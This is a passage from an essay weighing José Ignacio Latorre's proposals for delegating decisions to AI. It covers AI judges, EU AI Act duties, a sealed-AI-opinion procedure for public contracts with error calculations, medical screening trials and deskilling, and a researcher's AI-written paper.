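Latorre's condition only partly reconciles his two views, because somebody has to choose the measure. If the company that sells the system chooses it quietly, that is very close to the coded interest he warns about.

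### A right to a human judge

Margarita Padilla, a programmer who spoke at the same seminar as Baeza, objects to decisions that come without reasons. Her doctor told her to take cholesterol pills because of her risk factors but could not say what those factors were, since the machine had not listed any. Padilla told La Marea that if a judge in a rape case remarks that the victim wore a miniskirt, people at least have something to argue against. Casacuberta also wants people at the end of the chain who can explain their decisions.

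In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner objected that the fluent reasons language models give for a decision may not be what produced it. But he believes something similar about judges, whose published reasons can differ from how they decide. He also described an experiment in which judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. He still prefers that a human make the close calls, so that people can argue about them.

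A better argument for human judges is that there are many of them. If one judge in five is prejudiced against a defendant's group, the defendant has an 80% chance of getting one of the others, and an appeal goes to somebody else. If every court uses the same prejudiced model, the defendant can't avoid it, even on appeal. But Casacuberta points out that bias is much easier to find in an algorithm than in a person, and easier to correct. Researchers can rerun one file a thousand times and change only the defendant's sex, which nobody can do with a judge.

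These arguments support letting a defendant insist on a human judge, at least on appeal. They are weaker grounds for denying a machine judge to someone who wants one. For example, an unlikeable defendant with precedent on his side might reasonably prefer GPT-4o to a human judge.

### What EU law requires of AI in courts

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026,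 extended the deadlines.

Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

The AI Act's preamble says that the final decision must remain with a human, but a preamble is not binding by itself. EU data protection law does restrict decisions with legal effects that a machine makes alone, and a parallel rule covers criminal justice. National law can make exceptions if it includes safeguards, which in criminal cases must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene. A country that wanted AI verdicts would also have to reconcile them with the right to an independent and impartial tribunal.

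The July amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need such data because they cannot compare false flags between ethnic groups without knowing, or at least estimating, which group each person belongs to.

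## Which decisions should people hand over to machines?

Latorre raises this question in *Ética para máquinas*, but Rexachs del Rosario doesn't report an answer. Latorre comes closest to answering it with the public contract in his 2026 essay.

### A sealed opinion on a public contract

In Latorre's example, a public authority holds an open competition for a new building, with a list of requirements and some reasonable conditions. He adds an AI, trained with "minimal bias", to the people choosing the winner. The AI's judgement and its reasons stay secret until the people have discussed the bids and made their choice.

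If the AI chose the same bid as the panel, that bidder wins the contract unanimously. If it chose another, the panel must explain why it disagrees, and the dispute goes to a higher body. If the AI was wrong, people have to review its training. Otherwise, its choice prevails over the panel's. Latorre concludes that corruption in public contracting will gradually disappear.

The secrecy matters because a panel that saw the AI's opinion first could copy it or, if bribed, prepare excuses for ignoring it. Under Latorre's procedure, a bribed panel has to back the worse bid without knowing whether the AI will contradict it.

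Latorre gives no figures, so suppose the panel picks the better of two bids 80% of the time and the AI does so 90% of the time. Their errors may be independent, so that the AI is equally likely to err whether or not the panel does. Or the AI may err only when the panel also errs.

| Out of 100 contracts | Independent errors | AI errs only where the panel does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
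| Only the AI right | 18 | 10 |
| Only the panel right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 10 |

If their errors are independent, the panel and the AI agree on 74 contracts, and only two of those (2.7%) go to the wrong bidder. The other 26 go to the higher body. If the higher body always sided with the AI, the total error would be 10%, the same as for the AI alone, so the panel would add work without reducing errors. If the higher body catches half of the AI's eight errors among those 26 contracts and never overturns a correct opinion, the total error falls to 6%.

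A real higher body would sometimes overturn a correct opinion. Say that in disputes it catches a share *c* of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct opinions. The total error is then

0.02 + 0.08(1 − *c*) + 0.18*f*,

which beats the AI alone only if *f* is less than about 0.44*c*. A body that catches half the errors but overturns more than 22% of the correct opinions does worse than having no people at all.

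The last column is more worrying, because an AI trained on past awards may well repeat the mistakes of past panels. The panel and the AI now agree on 90 contracts, and 11% of those go to the wrong bidder without any review. The higher body reviews only the ten disputes, so even if it decides them all correctly, as the AI does, the total error can't fall below 10%. That is still half the panel's own error rate, but agreement between the panel and the AI is much weaker evidence of a correct award than it seems.

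Latorre's rule for correcting the AI has the same gap. People review the AI's training only after a dispute, so they never learn from the errors it shares with the panel. They could fix this by also sending a random sample of unanimous awards to the higher body.

### Would corruption fade?

Some of it probably would. If a builder bribes the panel to choose a worse bid and the AI picks the better one nine times out of ten, the bribe usually leads to a dispute instead of a contract. Bribing panels then becomes a bad investment, as long as the higher body is honest.

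But there are other ways to cheat. Latorre starts from an open competition with reasonable conditions, but a corrupt official can write conditions that only one company meets. Companies can also agree in advance who will win and submit weak rival bids. In both cases the favoured bid is the best one available, so the AI and an honest panel would both choose it. A company can also bid low and have a friendly official raise the price once building starts. And if past panels took bribes from a certain builder, an AI trained on their awards may rate that builder highly, which would make the next corrupt award look legitimate.

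The panel also has a reason to avoid disagreeing with the AI, since it would have to write a justification and defend it before a higher body. After a few dozen contracts, the members could roughly predict the AI's answer and save themselves trouble by giving the same one. They would then be copying the AI despite the seal, and their errors would start to match its own, as in the last column of the table.

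Latorre's conclusion is therefore plausible for bribed panels but too optimistic for public contracting as a whole. He also presents the case as an example of AI speeding up people's dealings with the administration. But if the errors are independent, about a quarter of all contracts would go to a higher body, which would be unlikely to save time.

### Using a machine or delegating to it

The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina (Cortina Orts, 2019) distinguished sharply between using intelligent systems to make decisions and delegating to them decisions that matter in people's lives. Her lecture to Spain's Royal Academy of Moral and Political Sciences, *Ética de la inteligencia artificial*, begins with a 2018 election in Tama, in western Tokyo, where a campaign offered voters a robot as mayor. Its backers promised to end corruption, and the robot came third with 4,013 votes. If one of the men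 behind the campaign had stood for office and asked the robot for advice, he would have been using it to make decisions, whereas letting the robot govern would be delegating them.

Her rule is that a human must always make the final decision and give reasons for it if necessary. She thinks only people can set their own goals and laws, so only people can be responsible. One of her examples, taken from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington whose principal and pupils' parents thought very highly of her. The city dismissed Wysocki because an algorithm gave her a low score based on her pupils' reading and mathematics results. The score made up half of her evaluation. She asked how the consultancy behind the algorithm had reached it, but got no answer.

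Latorre's contract case clearly begins as use of AI rather than delegation to it, since the panel makes its choice without seeing the AI's opinion. Latorre doesn't specify who sits on the higher body, but if its members are people who study the dispute and explain their ruling, humans also make the final decision.

But he puts the burden of proof on the people. The AI's choice prevails unless it was wrong, which may be impossible to show because nobody builds the losing design to compare. When two bids are about equally good, the higher body may find no error on either side. The machine's output then settles the matter, so the decision has been delegated to it. Latorre could avoid this by letting the panel's choice stand unless the higher body finds that the panel was wrong, but then a bribed panel would win the close cases.

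Cortina Orts also mentions Vital, an algorithm that a biotechnology investment fund put on its board in 2014. It decided where to invest together with the human members, and it had the casting vote. Latorre's AI could have more power than Vital, because it could defeat a unanimous panel, while a casting vote counts only when the people are evenly split.

Latorre and Cortina also disagree about whether machines can have an ethics. In *¿Ética o ideología de la inteligencia artificial?*, Cortina (2024) calls educating machines in moral values pure speculation for now. She suggests that nobody can really understand a moral law without a human body and a conscience. The contract case hardly depends on this, because it needs an AI that judges bids well, whether or not it understands why taking bribes is wrong. Cortina could therefore accept most of the procedure while rejecting Latorre's "categorical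 yes".

### Doctors who keep the decision

Latorre has less to say about medicine. In 2017 he already expected AI and quantum computing to transform it, according to the interviewer's paraphrase in *Entrevista a José Ignacio Latorre*. In the 2026 essay he lists personalised medicine, or treatment fitted to the individual patient, among the areas where AI will bring beneficial changes. Estebaranz's review, *Etica para máquinas*, also includes the doctors of the future among the machines that make decisions. Neither source explains whether a human doctor would still make the final decision.

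*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a large Swedish trial in which doctors handed part of the work of breast screening to an AI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with the AI. The AI first scored each scan for risk, and usually only one radiologist read it unless the score was high. The radiologists could see the AI's findings, but they decided which women to call back. They detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with the AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

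The radiologists still made the diagnosis, but the AI's score generally determined how many of them read a scan. Delegating this smaller decision was largely why the radiologists had 44% less reading to do in the trial's interim results. Whether to delegate "medicine" is therefore too broad a question. A hospital can let a machine order the queue and leave the diagnosis to its doctors.

The order of a waiting list can decide who lives. Llano Alonso (2024), in *La ética de los algoritmos*, describes the algorithm that Britain's National Health Service introduced in 2018 to rank patients for donated livers. Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, was 28 when her liver began to fail. Her family asked specialists how the algorithm calculated her score, but none could answer with certainty. She could not appeal, and the doctors could not override the result. Many liver specialists came to suspect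 that the algorithm disadvantaged patients under 45. Meredith received a liver in 2023, after a team of doctors compared the candidates' records without using the score.

Llano Alonso argues that people cannot check every algorithmic decision, because there are too many and they come too fast, and that human supervision may be a placebo that calms the public without protecting it. This is a serious objection where a machine makes millions of small decisions, but Britain transplants only about a thousand livers a year. For decisions that rare and grave, a higher body like the one in Latorre's contract case is feasible, and it would have given Meredith somewhere to appeal.

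### Ethical decline

Latorre's main worry about delegation is that people who hand decisions to machines will become worse at making them. He argues that people built strong machines and went to the Moon, but their bodies weakened, and now they pay to go to the gym. They also built machines that calculate and forgot how to divide, so nobody can go back to pencil and paper when a program fails. Now that AI can decide, he infers that people's ability to decide between good and evil will weaken in the same way. He also predicts that people will blame the AI when a decision is wrong.

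Some evidence suggests that a skill can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting growths is also a visual skill, so we can learn little from the study about conscience.

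The evidence on calculators is less favourable to Latorre. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 studies. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade. Those pupils were still practising, while many adults who can no longer divide have probably stopped, so the machine may matter less than whether people keep practising.

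This makes a general ethical decline less likely than Latorre suggests. People make moral decisions all the time, with their children and friends and at work, and they would still do so if AI awarded every public contract in Spain. The greater risk is to more specialised judgement, such as an official's sense that a tender is unfair or a doctor's sense that another operation would be cruel.

Latorre's own examples also show that losing an ability can be a fair exchange for what a tool provides. In the book's free pages, he calls anyone with a tool an "augmented human", including a very short-sighted person whose glasses let them get about alone and treat someone else's wound. Few people would give up lifts, even though climbing stairs would strengthen their legs.

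The analogy, though, understates the danger in one respect. A person with weak legs can tell whether a lift works, and anyone can check a calculator with a second one. But people need moral judgment to tell whether a machine has made a morally bad decision, and that is the ability Latorre expects them to lose. A second machine is not much help as a check if it learned from the same examples.

The contract case contains a partial answer that Latorre doesn't point out. The panel has to decide before it sees the AI's sealed opinion, so its members keep practising their judgment. Radiologists who see an AI's marks as they read a scan get less practice. The seal also makes blame harder to shift, because the panel's choice is on record before anyone knows what the AI chose. If ethical decline is as dangerous as Latorre believes, preventing it is a better reason for the seal than preventing corruption.

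### The postdoc's paper

Delegation has already become a practical problem at Latorre's own centre, as he described in a talk for Aprendemos Juntos. The details here come from Video Highlight's *Inteligencia artificial*, a machine-made summary of the talk, and may not be exact. A postdoctoral researcher used AI on his research problem, got back a complete scientific paper and considered publishing it as his own work. Latorre discussed the matter with the centre's 25 lead researchers, including whether it was ethical to accept papers that no human had written, and they agreed to hold a retreat to talk it over.

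So they postponed a rule, at least then. This is probably the paper Latorre mentioned to Palomo. If so, the person who guided the AI ended up signing it.

Anyone who signs a paper claims credit for it and accepts responsibility for its errors. Cortina's rule about giving reasons suggests a test of whether the postdoc can take that responsibility. If he can check each step and defend it to a critic, he can honestly answer for the paper, though he should still disclose that an AI wrote it. If he can't, nobody can answer for it. The test will become harder to pass if Latorre is right that superintelligence will advance far beyond human science. Even a postdoc who passes has missed the practice of solving the problem himself, which is how researchers learn to check such work.

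### A contract among nature, people and AI

Latorre's remedy is a new social contract, an idea he takes from philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau. In his summary, people who join a society give up some freedoms in return for the group's protection. He thinks people now need new terms because control of society is passing from humans to non-human intelligence.

The contract would be between nature, humans and AI. Nature would become part of the sovereign, and people would have to respect its will. People would have to settle among themselves what the young owe the old as lives grow longer, and how to handle mass migration. They would also have to settle with machines who supports those whose jobs disappear. Latorre sees no alternative to a universal basic income. He also wants government, legislature and courts to remain separate, and he accepts that AI will help write the contract.

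He does not list the decisions that people should keep, so the essay leaves the book's question about delegation largely open. The three parties are also very unequal. A river cannot bargain or complain about a breach, so people would have to speak for it. An AI can produce arguments, but its positions depend on how a company trained it. People would first have to agree on who speaks for nature and who shapes the AI's positions.

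Latorre's hopes for open science are more practical. He would like every university to be able to build advanced models, and lawmakers to keep correcting their errors. That would help with the public contract, because an authority could collect sealed opinions from several universities' models. If the models had learned from different data, they would make the same errors less often, and their agreement would again be good evidence.

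The same procedure would suit the social contract. People could write their own draft before opening the AI's. Deciding what to delegate may be the most important decision, and Latorre already expects AI to take part in it.
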